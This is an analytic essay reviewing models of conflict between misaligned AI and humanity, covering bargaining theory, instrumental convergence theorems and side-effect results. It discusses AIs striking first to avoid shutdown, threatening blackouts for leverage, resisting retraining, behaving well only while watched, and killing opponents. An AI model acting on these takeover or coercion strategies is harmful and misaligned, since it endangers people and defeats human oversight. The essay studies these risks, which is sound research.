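Suppose an AI and humanity are competing for resources worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability 0.6, but it would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself, and people would lose 0.15. The AI can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, so it should refuse any deal that gives it less. People can expect 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, so they should accept any deal that leaves them more than that. Both sides therefore do better than war if a deal gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.75.

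The range exists because war would harm both sides, even if neither feels any goodwill, and its width is the sum of the harm to each. In this model, an AI has a reason to settle if attacking would damage things it needs, and it would settle for less as that damage grew.

The argument also applies to powerful AIs. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AIs, describes an AI that thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over. It offers not to try if its developers agree not to delete it and to split things 80/20. An AI with a 99.9% chance might make a similar offer and ask for 99.9% of the reachable universe. As an AI becomes stronger, takeover gets easier, but it can also get better deals without fighting.

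In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects unaligned AIs to join society peacefully, campaign for legal rights, and then earn money and trade, rather than overthrow human institutions by force. Since trade can make both sides richer, he thinks such AIs might even benefit people overall.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes that the AI is misaligned, greedy and stronger than people, and reaches a less optimistic version of this conclusion. In its model, the AI can trade with people or steal from them. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, an AI that steals too much drives away those who produce what it wants, so it takes only part of what they make. The worst outcome happens only if several things go wrong at once, including people being unable to punish the AI and having nowhere else to go.

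Barnett argues well against the idea that an AI with different goals must attack. Many people have goals that conflict with their neighbours' goals, and most of them work for a living rather than rob their neighbours. But people are protected by property rights and courts, and few could defeat the police. An AI without legal rights has no such protection, so its best peaceful option is whatever its developers give it. If it tried to negotiate by first admitting that it wanted to take over, they would probably retrain it or switch it off.

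In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett proposes letting AIs pursue their goals openly within the law, so that they have less reason to deceive people or escape. This would make peace more attractive to them, raising S in the earlier rule. But it could also raise p and q, because an AI that can own property can buy robots and power stations, which could gradually reduce the harm an attack would do to its own goals.

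### Why the two sides might still fight

Even if a better deal exists, the two sides may not find it or trust it. Fearon argues that rational opponents fight mainly because they hide what they know or can't rely on each other's promises.

#### Hidden strength

In the example above, both sides agreed that the AI had a 0.6 chance of winning. Suppose instead the AI puts its chance at 0.8 and people put it at 0.5. The AI will now demand at least 0.7, but people will concede at most 0.65, so no deal is acceptable to both. This happens whenever the AI's estimate exceeds people's by more than the combined cost of war, which is 0.25 here.

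Goldstein thinks that such disagreements are especially likely between AI and people. A model's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war, and there are no earlier wars between AI and humanity to learn from. AIs and people may also analyse the same evidence differently. Some people might refuse to believe that an AI could be anything but an obedient servant, and so put their own chance of victory at 100%.

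Talking does not easily solve this, because each side gains by appearing stronger than it is. A side can also weaken itself by proving its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Fearon points out that Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely. An AI would have the same difficulty proving that it could defeat a company's security, since the company could then fix the weakness.

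#### Promises that become worthless

Even if both sides know everything, one may be growing stronger. Suppose that people and an AI divide resources worth 1 this year and again next year, and that a war this year would settle both divisions. The AI would win a war this year with probability 0.3 and one next year with probability 0.9. People would still lose 0.15 from fighting.

If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 in each of the two years, minus the cost of war, for a total of 1.25. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most everything this year, which is 1. Next year they would be too weak to resist, so the AI could take everything. People would therefore do better to fight now. If the AI's chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.5, people could count on 0.35 next year, so a peace deal could be worth up to 1.35 to them, which is more than they expect from war.

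The AI might sincerely prefer peace, but it has no way to bind itself once it is stronger. Fearon stresses that the weakening side fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear a later attack. His example is German leaders in 1914, who risked a European war partly because they feared how Russia would use its growing power. An AI might also attack first because it foresees that people will try to stop it before it grows stronger.

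Goldstein expects large and sudden increases in AI capability, so he considers this one of the main dangers and proposes a cap on improvement. The AI might have its own reason to accept a cap, since in Fearon's model a rising power can gain by giving up some of its new strength, because this makes an attack on it less likely.

Some agreements are hard to reach because they would change who is stronger. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Goldstein argues that an AI's right to improve itself and an off-switch raise the same problem, since any concession makes one side more powerful in the next negotiation. Fearon notes that this kind of problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession causes a large jump in power. Goldstein's argument therefore seems too pessimistic about self-improvement,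 since people could permit a little more computing power at a time and check the results. It is harder to see how an off-switch could be conceded in small steps.

#### The advantage of surprise

A side that gains a lot by striking first may not be able to trust any settlement. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can safely believe the other's promise.

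Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first, but only 0.45 if people did. The AI would then need a share of at least 0.65 to give up striking first, while people would give it up only if the AI's share were no more than 0.6. Both sides would still prefer many settlements to war, but any settlement would leave at least one side tempted to break it with a surprise attack.

Fearon doubts this has often caused wars by itself, since countries have lived beside each other for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more often leaves less room for agreement when something else has gone wrong. Surprise may matter more to an AI than to a country, because people could switch off many AIs within hours of learning what they intended. An AI would depend less on surprise as it spread to places people couldn't reach.

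#### Keeping a war limited

Enemies usually observe some limits, such as sparing cities or refusing to use poison gas. Goldstein argues that these limits work because each side has something similar to protect. AIs may have no cities or civilians of their own, and their data centres may be in human cities, where people would struggle to attack them without hurting other people. A conflict that began over something small could therefore spread to the power and communications systems that both sides use, even if neither wanted it to.

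#### Who would do the bargaining?

Readers of the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* questioned whether there would be two sides, and one doubted that humanity or the AIs would ever act as a single party. Goldstein replied that one AI, or several acting together, would only have to become powerful enough to compete with states. That is a fair answer, although a deal with one government or one AI would not bind the others.

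Another reader pictured AI disaster as more like a hurricane or a tsunami, which nobody can negotiate with. That would fit an AI without a coherent motive, which would not plan a war but couldn't be relied on to keep a bargain either.

### Threats that pay without an attack

An AI could also gain from being able to damage infrastructure without ever doing so. *The Causes of War*, a university lecture, calls this the "latent use of force". In the original example, the AI would accept no less than 0.5 of what is at stake, and people would concede no more than 0.75. If they settle halfway, the AI gets 0.625. Now suppose the AI becomes able to black out whole regions, which raises the harm a war would do to people from 0.15 to 0.35. People would then concede up to 0.95, and the halfway point would rise to 0.725. The AI would gain an extra tenth of everything at stake without causing a blackout.

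The AI gains from the threat only if a blackout would hurt people more than the AI. If the AI's own loss also rose by 0.2, it would accept as little as 0.3, and the halfway point would return to 0.625. The factory AI would therefore gain little by threatening its own grid, while an AI with copies in many regions could threaten one of them much more safely.

People also have to believe the threat. If a blackout would clearly harm the AI, they may think it is bluffing. The AI might then cause one to make its later threats believable, even if the blackout did it more harm than losing the current dispute would. Fearon describes governments that fight over minor interests because they fear that a concession would invite further demands, and small nations that fight losing wars to show that they are hard to subdue.

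Threatening to cause a blackout would be a poor strategy for most AIs today, because the threat would reveal their intentions to people who could still switch them off. The strategy becomes more dangerous once an AI is hard to remove. Such an AI would need a coherent motive, since its aim would have to last through a series of disputes, but it would not need to want a blackout for its own sake.

By the same reasoning, peace might not be good for people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining ensures only that neither side does worse than it would if talks failed. If an AI could take people's land and energy when talks failed, people might rationally accept a deal that left them poorer than they were before AI existed.

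In Mohseni's model, an AI that cares nothing for people shares resources with them only because it needs their work or because they could hurt it. Suppose people need 20% of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and this share is also enough to keep them working. Sharing leaves the AI with 80%, so it does better to share if it could achieve only 70% of its full output without people, and to keep everything if it could achieve 85%. Once it needs no human work at all, people can secure their 20% only if they could destroy more than 20% of what it could produce.

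People have less leverage from threatening to damage an AI's output as the AI grows more productive, since the same amount of damage is a smaller fraction of that output. Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that AI will become more independent and that people will lose this leverage. If both happen, the AI could leave people worse off without attacking them. Barnett may be right that compromise usually beats war, but we still wouldn't know how much people would keep in a compromise.

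### Rivals, weak AIs and killing

An AI could seize power without killing everyone. A very powerful one would have little military reason to kill people, because it could watch them and block any resistance with a tiny fraction of its resources. Whether it would spare them would still depend on other factors, including how many resources their survival would require.

A weaker AI might have more reason to kill. It might threaten to kill people to make a government back down, and carry out the threat if the government refused. Killing its opponents might also be the only reliable way to stop them from regrouping and switching it off. But a weaker AI is more likely to depend on people, so it would have good reason to stop well short of human extinction, even though its attack could kill a great many people.

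Conflict between AIs could be even more dangerous. An AI that already controlled the world would gain almost nothing in the long run by taking people's farmland or fuel to grow a few days faster. But if several AIs were fighting for control, those few days might decide which one won. Each might then take what people needed to live, even though all of them would have preferred an agreement not to.

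In such a conflict, staying peaceful might mean losing to a rival, so S would be low even for an AI that had been content before. Its dependence on infrastructure would also protect people less, because an AI that spares the power stations it uses still has reason to destroy its rival's, which may also supply people.

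## Whether most goals give an AI reason to seek power

The AIs in these conflicts want more power than people would willingly give them. Most AIs will have ordinary jobs, such as running a factory, and it isn't obvious why they would want power at all. The usual answer, called the instrumental convergence thesis, is that survival and resources help with so many goals that most AIs would have reason to pursue them. If this is right, the factory AI could have a reason to seek power without wanting to rule. This alone wouldn't give it a reason to destroy anything, because the resources it would want include power stations and machines.

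### From useful power to disaster

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, made an early version of the argument in 2008. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) illustrates it with a paperclip maximiser, which has a reason to avoid being destroyed if it expects its destruction to mean fewer paperclips. It also has reasons to gather resources that it can turn into paperclips and to keep its goal, since an AI with a different goal would make fewer of them.

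Omohundro called these tendencies "basic AI drives". Bostrom, who developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, finds the word "drive" misleading, because most people have a good reason to file a tax return, whatever else they want, without feeling a drive to do it. He adds that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy.

Bostrom's thesis starts from the claim that certain things would help with most goals and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates these two claims and adds a third, which the case for catastrophe also needs:

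- Power would help an agent achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently and catastrophically lose power.

It is plausible that power is useful for most goals, but some definitions of "power" make this trivial. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition, but so is anything else you can get that way, such as birthday candles.

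Even if power would help an AI achieve most goals, it doesn't follow that the AI would seek power, because people often don't pursue things that would be useful to them. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many projects, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because the money isn't worth the time it would take to get. Thorstad could use the money in a bank, but he wouldn't rob one even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

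Some people have told Gallow that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligent AI much less. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know an AI's costs without knowing its desires. Gallow is partly right, since an AI that disliked stealing would still dislike it after becoming more intelligent. But greater skill makes plans faster and less likely to fail, and that matters for almost any goal.

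If the first two claims are right, we should expect the factory AI to try to get more generators and spare parts, and perhaps some influence over the grid operator. We should expect it to cause a blackout only if it would gain more than it lost by doing so. Several researchers have tried to make such predictions more precise with mathematical models.

### An AI that takes whatever pays for itself

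Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions, such as a factory, a meadow and a town. Each region is in some state, and at each step the AI chooses an action in every region. Some actions need resources, such as energy, materials or technology, and others produce them. The AI can use resources from one region in another.

The AI also has a utility function, which is a rule that gives each possible outcome a score. In this model, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the results:

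U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ(sᵢ) is the AI's score for it. The AI follows the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if the region's score is the same whatever happens there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and at some point produces more. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to make but eventually generate more than that. If an AI is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there doesn't interfere with its best plan elsewhere, then at least one of its best plans takes resources from that region. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then all of its best plans take resources from the region.

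An AI that cares a little about the region may still exploit it. Suppose the factory AI could cover a meadow with solar panels, which would repay the energy used to build them and power the production of 500 extra units. If the AI is indifferent to the meadow, it will build the panels or exploit the meadow in some other way. If it cares about the meadow, but the difference between the meadow's best and worst states is worth only 300 units to it, it will still exploit the meadow, because it values the 500 extra units more. If the difference were worth 800 units, we could not tell from the theorem what the AI would do.

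#### When taking something destroys it

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy world in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The AI can burn any digit for one unit of energy, leaving a permanent X in its place. It can spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose people live in a region that reads 0101, and the AI cares only about another region, which reads 0000. It will burn all four of the people's digits, leaving them with XXXX, and use the energy to turn the other region into 1111.

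If the AI instead cares only about the people's region, it will burn digits elsewhere and turn 0101 into 1111. People who wanted 0101 still lose what they had. So an AI that cares about what happens in a region can endanger the people there if its goals differ from theirs.

In this toy world, the AI can get energy from a digit only by ruining it, but real infrastructure is often more useful intact. Suppose a power station gives an AI 3 units of resources per step while it runs, or 10 units once if the AI scraps it. Over ten steps, scrapping it immediately would yield 10 units, while running it for nine steps and then scrapping it would yield 37. An AI that was indifferent to the station would therefore keep it running for nine steps and scrap it on the tenth.

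This supports the objection that destruction is self-defeating, but only for as long as the station is worth more to the AI intact.

#### Trade, and leaving people alone

Some critics of Omohundro argued that powerful AIs would become ethical, because cooperation and trade also help with most goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an AI in their model would trade only as long as it gained more from trade than from force.

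Suppose a town gives an AI 5 units of electricity at each step in return for goods that take the AI 2 units to make, so the AI gains 3 units a step. If it could seize the power station and run it using 1 unit a step, it would gain 4. It would then keep trading only if it would lose more by seizing the station than it would gain from the extra unit at each step. An AI that couldn't run the station without the town's engineers would have a much stronger reason to trade.

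Another critic had suggested that an AI would leave people alone because space contains so many resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that the AI could use resources from both space and Earth. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and living things store about another 100 million joules per square metre. A critic who thinks an AI would leave this energy alone would have to show that taking it would use more resources than it gained. This answer works well if the AI is indifferent to people and far stronger than they are. If people could fight back, taking the energy might well use more resources than it gained.

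#### What the model leaves out

The AI in this model knows what its actions will do and always finds the best plan. It treats other agents as predictable parts of its surroundings. It also exists outside the world it acts on, so nothing can damage it unless the modeller adds a special rule. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge these limits and say that the model describes what a powerful AI would do if it could find a way. The AI's separation from the world is the most serious limit for the question of self-defeating attacks, because a model in which the AI can't lose its power supply doesn't test whether it would risk losing it.

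Thorstad doesn't find the theorems surprising. He cares little about coffee beans and grinds them up every morning, so he would expect an AI that cared nothing for people to treat them badly. He also isn't alarmed that an AI might sometimes move resources from one region to another, since governments do this all the time. He would be alarmed if most AIs would take enough resources to disempower humanity permanently, but the theorems don't show this.

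Thorstad also notes that designers could make the AI give the human region a very high weight, so that it would move resources there from elsewhere. But a high weight would not have saved the people who wanted 0101, because the AI was already spending everything on their region, and they needed it to value the right pattern. Thorstad replies to this sort of worry that the theorems don't show that human preferences are too complicated for an AI to learn. He is right, but the theorems also don't show that training will make an AI adopt those preferences.

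Another of his suggestions is to have the AI estimate the probability that people would judge an action not to be morally catastrophic. It could then multiply the action's value by that probability or its square, or rule out any action whose probability is too low. Suppose a safe action is worth 50 and a dangerous one is worth 1,000, with a probability of 0.1. Multiplying by the probability reduces the dangerous action's value to 100, so the AI still chooses it, while multiplying by the square reduces it to 10, so the AI chooses the safe action. But if the dangerous action were worth 10,000, even squaring would leave it worth 100, and the AI would choose it again. A minimum probability would rule it out however valuable it was, provided that the AI estimated the probability honestly and correctly. Even maximisers therefore need not be dangerous, though developers might not be able to train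 a powerful AI to work this way.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Alexander Turner and colleagues took another approach in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), asking which choices would be best under most of the goals an AI might have. Thorstad presents a simplified version of their theorem, which a small decision tree can illustrate.

Suppose an AI can shut down, or it can stay on and then go to room A or room B. Wherever it ends up, it stays for good. The three endings are worth 1, 2 and 3 to it, but nobody knows which is worth which. There are six possibilities:

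| Value of shutting down | Value of room A | Value of room B | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases because it leaves two endings open, while shutting down leaves one. This holds even if the AI doesn't value being on for its own sake. With nine rooms instead of two, shutting down would be best in only a tenth of cases.

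The theorem extends this to much larger trees. If one choice gives an AI all the kinds of future that another does, and perhaps more, then at least as many of the possible ways to rearrange the values among the states will favour the first choice as favour the second. This holds whatever the values are and however much the AI discounts the future.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well the AI could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

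Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the total reward the AI would collect if it acted perfectly from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The number γ is how much the AI values each step's reward compared with the previous step's. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns the future, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an amount per step.

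In the example, shutting down is worth 2 on average, so that state has a power of 2. If the AI stays on, it can choose the better room, which is worth 2 in the first two cases and 3 in the other four. Staying on therefore has a power of 16/6, or about 2.7.

A long blackout would shut down an AI that runs on the public grid, so the theorem suggests that most goals would give such an AI reason to protect the grid, at least until it had another source of power. Turner and colleagues go further and conjecture that far-sighted AIs will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that the theorem doesn't prove this. An AI can keep its own options open without taking away everyone else's, and people may even give it options it wouldn't have without them.

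#### Dreamland

Thorstad also doubts that counting states can predict what an AI will do. Suppose its designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the AI can never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland had ten rooms in the example above, ten of the twelve possible endings would be there, so the best ending would be in Dreamland in ten out of twelve cases. By the same reasoning as before, most AIs would choose to go there.

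If AIs would do this, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would not, because counting sheep in one room is much like counting sheep in another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what they will choose, including whether they would resist shutdown.

He makes a similar point about a person who could help an old woman, insult her, mug her or murder her. Three of the four options are harmful, but that doesn't make harm likely, because most people want to help her or at least don't want to hurt her.

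The number of goals that favor seeking power would matter more if training gave AIs goals more or less at random. Developers choose what to train for, but they don't control exactly which goals result. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli suggested in 2022 that different rewards would train different goals into an AI, so most rewards would still produce AIs that sought power. They called this speculation, and Thorstad says it goes well beyond what they proved. The theorem also describes AIs that always take the best action for their goals, and training produces only approximations of these.

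### An AI with random desires

Gallow tests the thesis with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are random. The value Sia gives each possible future is random under three rules: every future has the same expected value, values above and below that average are equally likely, and learning the value of one future reveals nothing about the value of any other.

In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. With more acts, or a series of choices, Gallow finds that Sia is biased in three ways.

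The first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the value of each future is drawn independently from the same bell curve. An act that is sure to lead to one future is worth whatever that future is worth. An act that could lead to any of four futures, with equal chances, is worth the average of their values, which varies only half as much. The uncertain act is therefore less likely to be either the best option or the worst.

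Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose that if she keeps them, she can choose prize A or prize B, but if she changes them, she will take A. She judges these three possible futures by her current desires, and she keeps those desires in two of them. If the values she assigns to the three futures are independent draws from the same bell curve, she has a two-in-three chance of keeping her desires.

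The last bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. If someone offers Sia one of five prizes each day, and the game ends when she takes one, she should take the first prize only if it is the best of the five, so four times out of five she will wait. The theorem of Turner and colleagues rests on much the same reasoning.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. A bias towards more choices can make survival less likely. Suppose Sia, an AI with random desires, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. More possible plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so she will usually prefer to play. An AI with a simple errand may not want more resources either. If it only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to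 gather resources would delay the delivery.

The biases are also weak. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to choose either. Similarly, Sia could be slightly more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still very unlikely to do it. Gallow adds that killing everyone might leave more to chance, because it would depend on how people fought back. It might also leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents often give her decisions to make.

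The same considerations mostly count against an attack on the grid. The effects would be hard to predict, and an AI that lost its own electricity would have no further choices. But random desires are less reassuring when there are only a few options. Gallow proves that in a single choice between three acts, Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one, including an attack on the grid if that is one of the three. Real AIs have more options, and training does not produce random desires, so this figure does not predict what they would do. It does show that Gallow's reassuring conclusion depends partly on which options Sia has.

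#### Replies to Gallow

When Gallow posted a draft called *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023) online, several readers objected that the values of different futures are not independent. A paperclip maximiser gives almost the same value to a future with 1,000,000 paperclips as to one with 1,000,001. Under Gallow's rules, it might strongly prefer the first.

Another reader argued that most random goals would favour gaining technology and resources early, because these give an AI more control later. Gallow agreed that there are more plans of this kind, but replied that they also tend to be less predictable, which counts against them. Gallow did not know which effect would be larger.

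The reader answered that Gallow had compared whole plans, while the thesis is about first moves. Suppose an AI has ten possible plans, and nine of them begin by gathering resources. If all ten are equally likely to be the best, the AI will still begin by gathering resources nine times out of ten.

The reader also proposed a case in which nothing is uncertain and the number of choices stays the same, so neither of Gallow's effects applies. In a simplified version, an AI has 1,000 steps to turn a dial. It can turn the dial by 0.01 at each step, or spend the first step getting better technology and turn it by 0.1 at each of the other 999. It can move the dial up to 10 in either direction without the technology and up to 99.9 with it. If its favourite setting is equally likely to be anywhere in the wider range, it will need the technology about 90% of the time.

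This argument works only if the AI cares mainly about where the dial ends up. If it gave an independent random value to every possible sequence of turns, as under Gallow's rules, better technology would have no special advantage. The AIs that companies want to build seem closer to the first kind, because a company that asks for higher output cares about the output and not much about which of many similar routes leads to it.

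Gallow asked critics which distribution of desires they would use instead. Another reader argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that training actually produces. That seems right, and it is a problem for any argument that relies on counting goals. Neither Gallow's results nor the theorem of Turner and colleagues shows whether trained AIs will seek power.

### How much power is enough?

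An AI might need some power for its goal but not a dangerous amount. Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. On this view, action X rather than action Y promotes goal G if

P(G | X) > P(G | Y)

that is, if the goal is more likely to be achieved after X than after Y.

Seeking vast resources will help an AI achieve almost any goal more than seeking none will, but an AI will rarely have only those two options. Sharadin compares this to a man called Brett. For almost any goal he might have, Brett has a reason to eat people rather than eat poison, but this is only worrying if he has nothing else to eat.

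For many goals, vast resources are no more useful than moderate ones, and the worry is about AIs seeking vast resources. Someone who wants a stick of gum can buy it as easily with $1 as with $1 million, and someone whose goal is to be middle class would do worse with a fortune.

Sharadin accepts that this is less clear for open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, but replies that nobody has shown that most AIs will have such goals. He also points out that having vast resources is different from trying to get them, which is difficult and can fail badly.

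Suppose the factory AI has a 99% chance of meeting its production target for the year, and control of the grid would raise this to 99.9%. If trying to take control carried a 5% chance that the AI's owners would switch it off, its overall chance of meeting the target would fall to about 95%, so it would do better to leave the grid alone. If the risk were only 0.1%, the overall chance would rise to 99.8%, and the attempt would be worthwhile. An AI that cared only about its target might therefore behave well only while people could catch it.

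Sharadin's argument succeeds against the claim that almost every goal gives an AI reason to seek extreme power. It is less reassuring about the goals companies are likely to choose, because many businesses want as much profit or growth as they can get. The share of open-ended goals like these among all possible goals is weak evidence of how often businesses will give them to an AI.

Even then, the AI in this example would want to control the grid and keep it running. To conclude that it would damage the grid, we would also have to assume that it couldn't gain control any other way or that it no longer needed the electricity.

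### Would an AI protect its goal?

Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to protect its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. An AI that does so has a reason to resist retraining, and if it expects retraining soon, it may have little to lose by attacking early.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject this argument. They distinguish between choosing suitable means to a goal and choosing goals for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only the choice of means. They argue that an agent who gives up a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal when it stops pursuing it.

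In an example from Southan, Ward and Semler, which a critic simplified in the LessWrong discussion of their paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. She paints on the first day, doesn't press the button, and stops on the second day because she no longer cares about the wall. According to Southan, Ward and Semler, she is never irrational about means, because she works towards the goal for as long as she has it.

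The critic answers that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and needed to keep that goal to get one. Southan replied to similar objections that an agent can foresee that its present goal will fail and still consider this irrelevant, because it will no longer have that goal by then.

Much of this disagreement depends on how an agent values the future. Suppose the factory AI could either make 1,000 units a day for ten days, or make 1,000 units on the first day and then change its goal to polishing the floor. If it judges all ten days by its present goal, it would lose 9,000 units by changing. But if it judges each day by the goal it will have that day, it may see no loss, because a well-polished floor will satisfy its new goal.

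Another commenter said that an agent of the second kind would be very odd, because if it could change its own goals, it would want to switch at once to an extremely easy one. Southan denied that the argument implies this. The paper claims only that an AI would not be irrational about means if it gave up its goal, which leaves open whether any AI would do so. He also accepted that an AI might keep its goal for other reasons.

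The timing problem shows that rationality about means may not require an agent to judge the future by its present goals, but it gives little reason to expect that AIs won't judge it that way. A company that wants an AI to finish a five-year project needs one that cares today about what happens in the fifth year, and such an AI would usually see a change of goal as a threat to the project.

Bostrom allows that an AI may sometimes have reason to change its final goals. If it could make better deals by being trusted, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others check that it had done so. This would ease one of Fearon's problems, because an AI that was growing more powerful could then bind itself to an agreement it would otherwise break. An AI can therefore serve its original goal by either protecting or changing it, and neither requires an attack.

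### AIs that do not maximise

In these models, an AI searches for the best possible plan for its goal. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts points out that "goal-directed" can mean much less than this. Businesses have good reasons to want AIs that get things done, but an AI can do that without trying to maximize any quantity, just as a person can run a good bakery without trying to open as many bakeries as possible.

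Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein argue that existing language models do not behave as maximisers. A model asked to write a report will normally write one and stop, whereas a true maximiser would look for more computing power to make the report slightly better. This is good evidence against treating today's models as paperclip maximisers, but weaker evidence about future agents trained to pursue a result for months or years.

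Thorstad's related complaint, which he calls the wise fool problem, is that the theorists imagine AIs clever enough to overpower humanity but describe their minds with simple tools that leave out much of human thought. Existing models can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligent AI would fail to understand why taking over would be wrong. But an AI could understand this and not care, so the complaint is less convincing about AIs' goals than about their knowledge.

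Asking for less than the maximum doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose the factory AI will accept any plan that makes at least 1,000 units a day. It might choose an ordinary production schedule, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that it could also meet its target by building a second, more powerful AI to pursue the goal for it. If that AI were a maximiser, the modest target would do little good. A limit on output therefore needs to come with limits on the methods the AI can use.

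An AI could gain power without a coherent motive. Suppose an assistant has learned in training that tasks go better when it has wider access, so it asks for more permissions wherever it works, including at an electricity company. It has no overall plan and may never use most of that access. But once the company has given it control of the grid's switches, it has no steady aim that would make it either attack the grid or take care to keep it running.

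## Side effects of pursuing a goal, and why they are hard to predict

An AI can also do serious damage during ordinary work, without seeking power or wanting to hurt people. A side effect is a consequence of an action that isn't part of the action's goal. For example, the factory AI pumps hot water into the river because its goal gives it no reason to pay for a cooling tower.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, as saying that one of the most common patterns in writing objectives for AI systems is "omitting something from the objective that you do actually care about". The omission matters when the AI can raise its score by using up the thing left out, and is harmless if the AI has no use for it.

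### What happens to the things an objective omits

Suppose a town has ten units of electricity. The factory AI uses x units to make its products, and y units stay in reserve for everyone else. People want both, and the first few units of each matter most to them, so they value the split at

√x + √y

The best split is 5 and 5, which is worth 4.47 to people. But if the AI's score is √x alone, it will take all ten units, an outcome worth only 3.16 to people. The AI takes the reserve because each extra unit raises its score a little and emptying the reserve doesn't lower its score.

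Suppose the AI can't run unless two units stay in reserve, because the grid becomes unstable below that level. It will keep exactly two and use the other eight for production. People then get √8 + √2 = 4.24, which is nearly as good as the best split, so the AI's dependence on the grid helps them a great deal. But the AI would still keep only two units if the town's hospital needed four. If it moved its two units into private batteries, everyone else would have no reserve, and people would get √8 = 2.83, even less than when the AI used all ten for production. A self-interested AI protects only what it uses itself, which helps other people only while they share it.

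Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about many attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The AI's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the AI keeps changing the world as long as it can raise its score. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the AI could lower it and use the freed resources to raise its score.

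This doesn't yet show that people would be better off without the AI. If the factory had been closed before, with all ten units in reserve, people would have had √10 = 3.16 then too.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss is much larger. First, a big enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or bad. This is true, for example, if people gain less and less from each extra unit of one thing while they give up more and more of another. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the objective must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, an AI that keeps optimising a fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push people's welfare below any level we pick, however low.

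The electricity example doesn't allow a loss like this, because the reserve can't fall below zero. Suppose instead that y is the health of the river, which can keep getting worse, and that each unit of damage allows one more unit of output, x. People value √x + y, and the town starts with x at 9 and y at 1, for a value of 4. If the river's health can fall to −6, the AI will raise output to 16, and the value will fall to −2. If the river's health can fall to −90, the AI will raise output to 100, and the value will fall to −80.

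Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the objective because the others are harder to measure. The site's total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. In the model, people end up worse off than at the start whichever two of the four attributes the designers choose.

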